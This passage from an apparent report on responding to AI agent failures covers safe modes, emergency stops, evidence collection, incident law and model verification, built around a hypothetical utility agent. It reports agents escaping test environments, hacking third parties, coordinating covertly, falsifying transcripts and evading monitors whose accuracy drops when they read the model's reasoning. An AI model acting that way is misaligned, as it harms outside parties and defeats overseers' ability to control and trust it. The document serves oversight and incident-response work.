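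By then they knew that Spirit was sending measurements made during each transmission but nothing it had stored earlier. This suggested a problem with its flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, or with the software that read it. A corrupted copy of the computer's software was an unlikely cause, because the computer alternated between copies at each restart and the fault persisted.

On the fourth day the team repeatedly sent a command to start without the flash file system. Hardware processed this command, so it worked even though the software was failing. The software then set up a small, empty file system in working memory and started normally. Engineers commanded another shutdown and requested a beep, and this time they received none. They had regained control about 12 hours before Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was due to land.

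The setting for this "crippled mode" was lost whenever the power went off, so engineers had to send the command again each morning during the 11 days they spent looking for the exact cause. They also had to invent ways to collect diagnostic data without the file system. They did not erase the flash memory until they had recovered stored telemetry from the first day of the trouble. They then erased it in small pieces, checking both copies of the software after each one. Science work resumed the next day.

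The cause was a commercial file-system program that reserved working memory for files even after the rover had deleted them. One wrong setting let the program take more and more memory, and another made it silently freeze a task when no memory was left. A health monitor detected the frozen task and restarted the computer, which read the same file system and ran out of memory again. The frozen task also held a lock that other tasks needed, which blocked the nightly shutdown and the stored telemetry.

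Some of the software engineers had known that the program's use of memory might be a problem, but the schedule allowed three years from concept to launch, and they never finished studying it. Spirit reported its free memory, but in a format that the usual analysis tools could not read, and only a few people knew the figures existed. After the failure, engineers found the same decline in free memory in unanalysed data from a rehearsal on Earth.

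The team later changed the software so that it would enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts, and so that engineers could make the setting survive a loss of power. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode, an idea that came from Mars Pathfinder. They considered a fixed limit on the program's memory the correct repair. The limit was easy to add, but they explain that the team left it out because it might have exposed other untested behaviour, and testing it would have used up much of the rover's limited life.

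### A safe mode for an AI agent

An AI agent needs a similar reduced state, in which it can take few actions but people can still observe and control it. As with the logs, the operator has to build this state before deployment. On an isolated network, the provider cannot add it afterwards or trigger it from outside.

The trigger should depend on the agent's actions wherever possible. JPL prefers direct measurements to derived ones, and a model's explanations can mislead an AI monitor that reads them. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of that model's actions when the monitor could read this reasoning, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.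 At the utility, the trigger could be a safety order that closes without an inspection record. A single case should be enough to stop the system because somebody could get hurt, whereas the system could keep running through a database timeout unless the fault persisted.

After the trigger, software outside the agent should withdraw the agent's permission to change anything and close its connections to other systems. The database and the network have to enforce these limits, because telling the model to stop is unreliable. When Anthropic replayed points near harmful actions by its model Claude Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came last in the input, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. In a limited set of further tests, the model often reacted to a blocked action by trying a similar one.

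Logging should continue throughout, on a machine the agent cannot write to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The operator then preserves the agent's files, its settings and the other records chosen before deployment. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, an administrator can pause the machine and copy its working memory and disk. The copy should include any tasks waiting in a queue, since these show what the agent would have done next.

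Meanwhile, somebody still has to schedule the crews. The utility's planners could do it by hand, or use a simple program that assigns crews by location and leaves every safety order open. The program would be less efficient than the agent, but people can read its rules and know what it will do. The planners should practise using their fallback now and then, because one that nobody has used for two years may not work when it is needed.

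Finally, the operator should name the person who may restart the agent. McDonald and Lightsey, in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, describe how Georgia Tech divided responsibility for commanding Lunar Flashlight, a small spacecraft bound for the Moon. A mission planner gave the final go or no-go for each command, and a different engineer sent it. The utility could let any shift supervisor stop the agent but require its head of maintenance to approve a restart, with an administrator carrying it out. The provider and the contractor would advise them, but neither should make the final decision, because the utility is responsible for the substations and the contractor's own changes may have caused the fault.

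Another safeguard, modeled on Cassini's timer, would be to let the agent's write access expire unless a person renews it. An agent that nobody is supervising would then drop into safe mode by itself.

### Shutdown, read-only operation or an earlier version

Instead of shutting the agent down completely, the operator can sometimes remove its permission to change anything and let it keep running, or replace it with an earlier version that worked.

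| Response | What it prevents | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Any further action by the agent | Saved logs and files, but working memory only if somebody copies it first | Halts useful work and may leave a task half finished |
| Read-only operation | Changes to records, if the database enforces the limit | The running system, which goes on producing new evidence | The agent can still read confidential data and give people bad advice |
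| Return to an earlier version | Faults that a recent change introduced | The faulty version, only if somebody saves it before replacing it | Does nothing about a fault that is older or lies elsewhere |

Read-only operation would suit the utility if the agent shows no sign of working around its limits. The agent would propose closures and a person would approve or reject them. At the rate the auditors found, 14 in 2,000 sessions, another 500 sessions should produce three or four more improper proposals, with complete logs and no danger to anyone. But the model may behave differently once it needs approval, so a run with no improper proposals would not prove that the fault is gone. Full shutdown is safer if the agent has tried to get around a restriction, or if investigators do not know everything it can reach.

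Reverting to an earlier version works best when a change came shortly before the trouble, as when OpenAI withdrew the excessively flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. At the utility, the contractor's adaptation may be the cause, but so may the inspection database or the deadline, and reverting would leave both in place. Spirit's computer alternated between copies of its software without any benefit, because each copy read the same overfull file system. This did help the diagnosis, since it made a corrupted copy a less likely cause. An operator can learn something similar by reverting, provided that it saves the newer version and changes nothing else at the same time.

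None of the three responses undoes what the agent has already done. The utility still has to reopen the 14 orders and send inspectors. It should reopen the orders by adding new entries to the database. Restoring the whole database from a backup would remove the improper closures, but it would also remove the record of how they happened.

### When stopping does harm

A common objection to automatic stops is that some tasks are more dangerous half finished than finished. JPL's rules allow for this. During a critical event, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet, fault protection has to make sure the event is completed, and the spacecraft's safety comes second until then. A spacecraft that stopped its engine to protect itself could fly past the planet, and the mission would be lost anyway.

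A stopped agent can leave a similar gap. Suppose the utility's agent cancels one crew's visit to a damaged substation in order to send a better equipped crew, but a stop takes effect before it books the second visit, so no crew is going. Software engineers commonly deal with this by grouping such changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or fully undoes. The stop should take effect between transactions. For longer operations, the operator can list in advance which ones the agent must finish and which ones people will take over. This list has to be short, and the model should have no influence over it, since a misbehaving agent could otherwise keep running by describing its work as critical.

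Some devices cannot safely stop wherever they are. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for vehicles, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The vehicle may have to drive further to reach that state, for example by leaving a traffic lane and parking on the shoulder.

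The extra driving can itself injure someone if the vehicle misjudges its situation. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but the software had misidentified the type of collision. A device's safe state therefore needs testing under the conditions in which the device will use it, including when its sensors or model have already gone wrong.

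Another objection is that stopping and restarting a system can destroy the evidence. On the Spirit rover, restarts wiped the antenna's position and created a misleading symptom, and each loss of power erased the crippled-mode setting. An agent can lose more, because its current session may exist only in working memory and many systems delete its temporary files as soon as the session ends. An automatic restart may also run the task again and overwrite the original results.

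Operators can reduce this loss by taking steps in the right order. Withdrawing write access takes seconds and destroys nothing, so it should come first. The operator can then pause the agent and copy its memory and files, leaving shutdown for last. If withdrawing the agent's permissions does not stop the harm, the operator should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. Automatic restarts should be off by default or, as on Spirit, delayed long enough for people to step in.

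### One hour at the AI Security Institute

The best documented emergency stop of AI agents so far took place in a government test, where the investigators controlled the machines and held all the transcripts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven advanced AI models on simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

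On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had acted against a real software project. The institute treated this as a security incident, halted every related test and blocked its own staff from using the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

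The staff stopped everything before they knew how much had happened. Over the following hours and days, they searched all 122 runs with automated tools and by hand. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. All 19 were directed at real people or organisations on the live internet, and some involved deception. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a person reviewing one agent's work had refused to approve it.

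The response to the alarm was quick, but the alarm itself came late, since the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. The monitoring that caught them was not designed to watch the agents. It detected an unusual kind of traffic, so an agent that had used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI has since begun introducing monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope. An isolated network like the utility's has no outside traffic that could reveal an agent's actions, so its operator would have to rely on alarms tied to the agent's work, such as the check on inspection records.

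Stopping one run would not have been enough, because one agent had left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The institute worked with the site's owner to remove them and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. An operator in the same position should search every place that other agents can read for anything an agent has left behind, and copy it before deleting it.

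### Restarting too soon

OpenAI's handling of the events before the Hugging Face break-in shows how a reasonable stop can fail when the system is restarted. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Eight days later, after a shared server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which protected the evidence well.

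OpenAI then rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By July 8 the agents had reached the public internet through a different weakness, and by July 13 they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. When the evaluations resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that agents had been using the server to exchange messages. The engineers had blocked the route the agents had used, but had not yet found out why the agents were looking for one or how they were working together.

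OpenAI has since changed its rules. If staff on call receive an alert about serious misbehaviour and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it would have changed the decision of June 27 unless staff could have shown that the alert was false. The rules are too new to have much of a record. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and on defining who can approve a restart.

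Finding every copy also took time. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, but it found another version still in light use and shut that down on July 29. All of these models were on OpenAI's own systems. A provider whose customers hold copies would need an up-to-date list of those customers, and each of them would have to shut down its own copies.

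### Letting the agent stop

Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up can make an emergency stop less likely. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model was attacking a practice target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours, as configured. The model looked for another way to complete the task, reached the real internet and eventually broke into an unrelated company's system.

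Anthropic later reran parts of this session with an added instruction. It allowed the model to end the task with a command, without penalty, if the model believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model found its target gone, it always ended the task within four turns. In reruns that started later, when the model was considering whether its surroundings were real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

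The exit therefore worked best before the model had committed to another route. The experiment does not separate the effect of the command from the effect of promising no penalty, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. But the difference is large, and an exit is very easy to provide.

The command a model uses to abort a task also has to work. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model realised it could not finish and tried to abort, but a configuration error in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it carried on with the task, broke into a third party's systems and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used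 up its token allowance.

If the first attempt to abort had succeeded, the session would have ended before the model reached the third party. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so nobody had investigated in response to the eight requests to stop. A failed attempt to abort should alone trigger safe mode, because it is a clear sign of trouble and easy to detect.

For the utility, the exit could be a command that marks a work order as needing a person, leaves it open and exempts it from the Friday deadline. The agent should have to give a reason, such as a missing inspection record, so that it does not hand back every difficult job. Engineers can test the command as Spirit's team tested the rover's shutdown, by using it and then checking that the session has ended.

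## Getting records from the customer

The utility has stopped its agent and copied the evidence, but the people who could interpret that evidence work for the provider, and the utility decides how much they see. It can answer written questions, run tests that the provider supplies, send redacted transcripts, let an investigator in, or lend a sealed copy of the whole system. Each option exposes more of the utility's business than the one before, so it makes sense to start with questions and ask for more only if the answers are not enough.

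### Written questions and supplied tests

Written questions can establish facts that the operator knows or can look up, such as when the trouble began or whether the contractor retrained the model, and the answers are easy to check before they leave a secure site. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has used this method to review Anthropic's account of its own risks. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, along with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report.

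Honest answers can still mislead. If the provider asks whether the inspection database was working, the utility's staff may say yes because it never crashed, although it timed out for ten seconds during one of the 14 sessions. The provider should instead ask for the database's raw reply and error code in each session. The provider also cannot learn about anything it did not think to ask about. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight".

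A test supplied by the provider depends less on what the operator's staff know. The provider writes a set of sample tasks and a short program that runs them and counts the results. The operator reads the program, runs it inside the network and sends back the counts. At the utility, the tasks could be several hundred invented work orders, some without an inspection record. If the agent closed some of the orders without a record even when the database correctly returned none, a database fault could not fully explain the problem.

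The test has to be large, because at the failure rate the auditors found, the agent would still get through 500 similar sessions without a failure about 3 per cent of the time. It is also hard to tell from counts why the agent acted as it did. The test examines the system as it is today, and by now the database may be faster and somebody may have rewritten the instructions. Security officers have good reason to distrust outside code on an isolated network, so the test program should be short enough for them to read in full.

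### Redacted transcripts

Transcripts let the provider see what input the model had when it acted. The nearest public example of a provider studying another organization's records comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026. The institute ran the sessions, and Anthropic had trained the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine sessions in depth and reviews the other eight. The institute published its own investigation alongside it. But testing models is the institute's job, and a bank or hospital would have more to lose by sharing its records.

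Redaction can remove the detail that explains a failure. Suppose an inspector at the utility filed the record for order 48172 under 48127, and a clerk then replaced each order number with a random code. The provider would see that the agent closed an order with no record, but not that a record exists under a nearly identical number. Using the same code for the same order throughout helps readers follow events, but it still hides the similarity between the two numbers. The utility should keep the originals and answer questions about particular redactions. Redaction also changes the text that the model read, so rerunning the model on a redacted transcript does not exactly repeat the original run.

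The choice of transcripts matters as much as the redactions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) measures how much one selection left out. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. To check how complete the set was, METR took random messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. It could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

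OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed it had found the agents behind six more. METR discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts only while working with the larger set. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead, but people who search for signs of what they already suspect tend to miss the rest.

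The utility could run the same check by picking 100 closed orders at random from the database server's own log and looking for the transcript behind each. If 30 had no transcript, the provider would know the collection was incomplete before drawing conclusions from it.

An outside request can also lead the holder of the records to find things it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents, using AI agents to find the relevant ones, but overlooked a set that should have been included. Its staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained the January incident in which a model had repeatedly tried to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

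### An investigator on site

A visit lets an investigator read original records and ask follow-up questions the same day. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice as the gaps in the data became clear. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

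OpenAI still controlled much of what the investigators could learn. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public one. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

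Commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed about how much the limits of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* matter. One objected that the team could not run the model behind most of the activity and had relied on AI to read the transcripts. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more. Both points are fair. The return visits greatly improved the evidence about what the agents did, but they could not make up for the team's inability to run the model.

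An investigation at a customer's site would be harder. OpenAI's staff understood language models and the company owned every part of the system, whereas the utility's staff may not know how the contractor's software builds a prompt. On a classified network, the investigator needs a security clearance and may have to leave all notes behind. METR also used about $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model to analyse its transcripts, but on an isolated network the only model available may be the one under suspicion. But the utility's 14 sessions total about 2.1 million tokens, so people could read the important parts themselves.

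### METR's access to Anthropic

METR obtained broader terms for its investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a signed eight-week agreement that the two sides can extend. It allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

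These terms deal with two weaknesses of the OpenAI visit, its short duration and its narrow window of dates. They also come close to METR's general requests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not mention running the models.

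The eight weeks after the announcement ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its access has grown in the meantime. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to assess the risks of Anthropic's models.

Investigators who are allowed to read evidence may still not be allowed to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they must take on trust, but cannot check the reasoning. The same could happen with the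 incident investigation.

### A sealed copy of the system

The most intrusive request is for access to the system itself. The operator copies the model, its software, its settings and the relevant data onto a machine that investigators can use but cannot copy from. The machine might be in a locked room at the operator's offices and log everything the investigators do. Investigators can then test an explanation by rerunning the agent with one condition changed.

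Even this copy is incomplete. It contains the inspection database as it was when somebody copied it, possibly weeks after the first improper closure, and it cannot include every other system or person the agent dealt with. The copied database might also never time out if it runs on a fast, idle machine.

If the contractor did not change the model's weights, the utility needs to lend only the instructions, the tool software and the database entries that the agent read in the 14 sessions. It could agree to that with fewer concerns.

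### How privacy rules affect a diagnosis

Privacy rules can hinder diagnosis even when a single company runs the model and holds the records. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's own service lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, acknowledged that internal privacy and security controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported as feedback. This kept the engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

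Anthropic did not estimate how much time the privacy rules added to the diagnosis. It also blamed tests that had failed to detect the problem and overlapping faults, which produced different symptoms on different platforms and a confusing mix of complaints. The account is good evidence that privacy rules hindered the diagnosis, but it does not show that they caused most of the delay.

In response, the company planned better tools for investigating users' feedback while protecting their privacy, rather than giving its engineers free access to conversations. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. An operator can similarly let an employee who sees the agent do something odd release that one session to investigators, who then get the record they need without opening all the others.

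### Reasons to refuse, and some answers

Customers have good reasons for limiting access. An agent's transcripts can reveal prices, suppliers and plans, and the provider may also serve the customer's competitors. The utility's transcripts list damaged equipment at named substations, which a saboteur could use. A contract can forbid the provider to train on the records or share them, but if they leak, a lawsuit cannot make the information secret again.

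Providers use much the same argument to protect their own records. Anthropic withholds some safety information from the public because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but lets outside evaluators read it and publish their reasoned conclusions. A customer could ask for a similar arrangement, in which an independent investigator reads everything at the utility and tells the provider only what it needs to repair the model.

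In a hospital, patients have the most to lose from sharing records, and they did not choose the AI system and may not know it exists. Removing their names may not be enough, because a rare illness and an admission date can identify someone. Investigators can read the records on site to avoid sending copies elsewhere, and can often start with a few sessions. But patients also benefit if the hospital finds out why its agent misread a dose, and refusing all access to protect their records would leave them exposed to the fault.

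Classified work is the hardest case. Details that seem harmless on their own can reveal an operation when combined, so even careful redaction may fail. Few people have both a security clearance and a deep knowledge of language models, and the government decides which of them may see the records, even when its own instructions may have caused the failure. An inspector general, who audits a department with some independence from its leadership, could check the investigation from inside, but the public would still have to take the result largely on trust.

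These objections apply much more strongly to open-ended access than to a request for the 14 sessions, a random sample of ordinary sessions for comparison, and the database's responses in both.

### What the law requires

None of the three main laws on AI incidents gives a provider or a private investigator a general right to a customer's transcripts. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it places duties on organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models.

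| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, its term for organisations that use AI in their work | From December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, under the agreed postponement | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
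| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which they train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
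| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Under these rules, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

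The provider must also monitor its system after the sale by collecting data on how it performs. Deployers may supply that data, but the Act does not give the provider a right to demand their transcripts. The authorities, however, can request logs from a provider, and deployers must cooperate with them. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

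These rules may not cover the utility. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, but it is debatable whether a maintenance planner is one. A contractor that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its legal provider, so the utility might owe its first report to the contractor and not to the company that trained the model. The 14 closures may not count as a serious incident unless they led to harm such as an injury or major disruption. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

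SB 53 covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report these to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The customer has no duty to tell the developer anything, so if the model runs on an isolated network and the customer stays silent, the deadline may never start. The RAISE Act, which New York amended to bring it closer to California's law, sets a shorter deadline but has the same gap.

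A court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit, but by then the dispute may be a year old, and the logs may be gone unless someone had a reason to keep them.

### What to put in the contract

A provider that wants a customer's records after a failure therefore needs the customer's agreement before deployment. Five terms matter most:

- The retention period should outlast the slowest check that might reveal a problem. Six months is a sensible minimum for quarterly audits, with a duty to keep everything once anyone suspects a fault.
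- The customer should notify the provider of suspicious behaviour within a day or so, even if nobody has suffered harm. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's distinction between an incident, which leads to harm, and a hazard, which plausibly could. The 14 closures might be only a hazard, but the provider would want to hear about them.
- Permission to replay sessions lets the provider run the recorded instructions and database replies through its own copy of the model. The contract should state where this may happen and whether the provider can use original text or only redacted text.
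- To protect confidential data, the parties should agree on who may read the records, when the reader must delete them, and a ban on using them for training. They should also settle what an investigator may publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four AI companies, opens with a statement of whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, and a contract could require the same.
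- The customer should name a person, and a deputy, who know where the logs are and have the authority to release them. Otherwise the provider's request may spend its first week passing between the legal department and the help desk.

Providers can insist on conditions when they have enough leverage. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices, listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), include isolating the test environment, telling the model what is out of bounds and monitoring each run as it happens. They do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, and they do not include handing over transcripts. A large customer may refuse a term that requires transcripts, as a defence ministry probably would,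 while a small one may have to accept the provider's standard contract.

A contract between the utility and the provider would not cover the contractor, which may have the only record of whether anyone changed the weights. The utility should hold the contractor to the same terms and have it deliver a copy of that record before the job is finished.

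## Checking which model and settings were running

An investigator who suspects that the utility's agent knowingly broke a rule should first rule out more ordinary explanations. Somebody may have installed the wrong model file, compressed the weights to a lower precision, fine-tuned the model or edited the system prompt. A tool may be faulty, or the agent may be reading an out-of-date copy of the rules. The serving software, which loads the model and handles requests to it, may have a bug. Checking for most of these faults takes minutes or hours, but missing one can waste weeks because a replica with the wrong settings may not reproduce the failure.

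In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had got worse. The company's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. From March 26, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour, so the model kept working without a record of why it had chosen its actions. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

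Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with that line. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. They withdrew the line on April 20. The three changes had reached different users at different times, which made them look like a general decline. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own staff missed the problems partly because they used different builds of the program from those its customers used. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun editing code before researching it. Her analysis described the symptom well, but finding the causes required access to the settings and the code.

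### From cheap checks to expensive ones

The times below are rough estimates for a deployment the size of the utility's. They assume the investigator already has the site's files or someone there to run the checks.

| Check | Time | Faults it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the live settings and system prompt with the approved versions | Minutes | An edited instruction, a changed temperature, an extra permission | Text that the software adds later |
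| Hash the model file and the other components | Under an hour | A wrong, altered or compressed model, an unlisted add-on | Changes that happen as the software loads or runs the model |
| Query each tool and document store directly | Hours | A broken tool, stale documents | Faults that come and go |
| Send fixed prompts to every server | Hours | Errors in the serving software or in routing | Rare faults and small changes |
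| Compare many answers, or token probabilities, with a reference copy | A day or so | A different model, even without access to its files | The reason for the difference |
| Compare a fine-tuned model with its original | Days | Some of what the fine-tuning taught | Lessons that rarely affect the model's output |

For the first check, investigators should use the prompt that actually reached the model, because the file everyone believes is in use may be an old one. For the third, an engineer can ask the inspection database for a record that exists, then for one that does not, and then force a timeout. The three replies should look different to the agent. If the agent looks up the utility's rules in a stored set of documents, the engineer should also check that the set includes the current rule on inspections.

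The easy checks are worth finishing even after one of them reveals a problem, because there may be another. Anthropic restored the higher default amount of reasoning on April 7, but the bug that deleted earlier reasoning stayed active until engineers fixed it on April 10.

### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint that helps protect a log against tampering, can also identify a model file. The provider hashes the file it delivered, the operator hashes the file on its server, and if the two hashes match, the files are identical. With a common method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes a few minutes on a disk that reads a gigabyte a second. The provider should send its hash separately from the model,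 since anyone who can replace the model could also replace a hash stored beside it.

A hash mismatch does not by itself show that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. Compression is easier to recognise, and the file size may be enough to identify it. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

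Along with the weights, the operator should list the version and hash of everything else that shapes the model's output, including the tokenizer (the file that defines how text divides into tokens), the template that arranges messages, the serving software, the system prompt, the tools and the stored documents. Investigators should also look for files that aren't on the list. LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and stores its changes in a small separate file, so the main file's hash still matches even though the model behaves differently.

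Hashes also cover only the files on disk at the time of the check. The serving software may compress the weights while loading them, or somebody may have restored the right file after the incident. If logs from the incident include the probability of each token the model chose, the provider can check what ran by feeding the same text through its own copy of the model and comparing the probabilities. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (2025) studies how to tell these differences from real errors by comparing correct setups on varied hardware with incorrect ones, such as a wrongly compressed model.

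Another approach is to save compact hashes of the model's activations as it runs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one such scheme, TOPLOC, which lets a checker later detect that somebody swapped the model, the prompt or the precision. The scheme works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. The utility could do so, but only if it had set up the scheme before the failure.

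### Three faults with an unchanged model

When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran exactly the same software. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. Three faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 showed that a lot can go wrong even when the model stays the same. Privacy controls made those faults harder to diagnose.

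The first was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). It grew worse from August 29, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

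The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It corrupted the choice of tokens, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* gives the example of Thai or Chinese characters appearing in English answers. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

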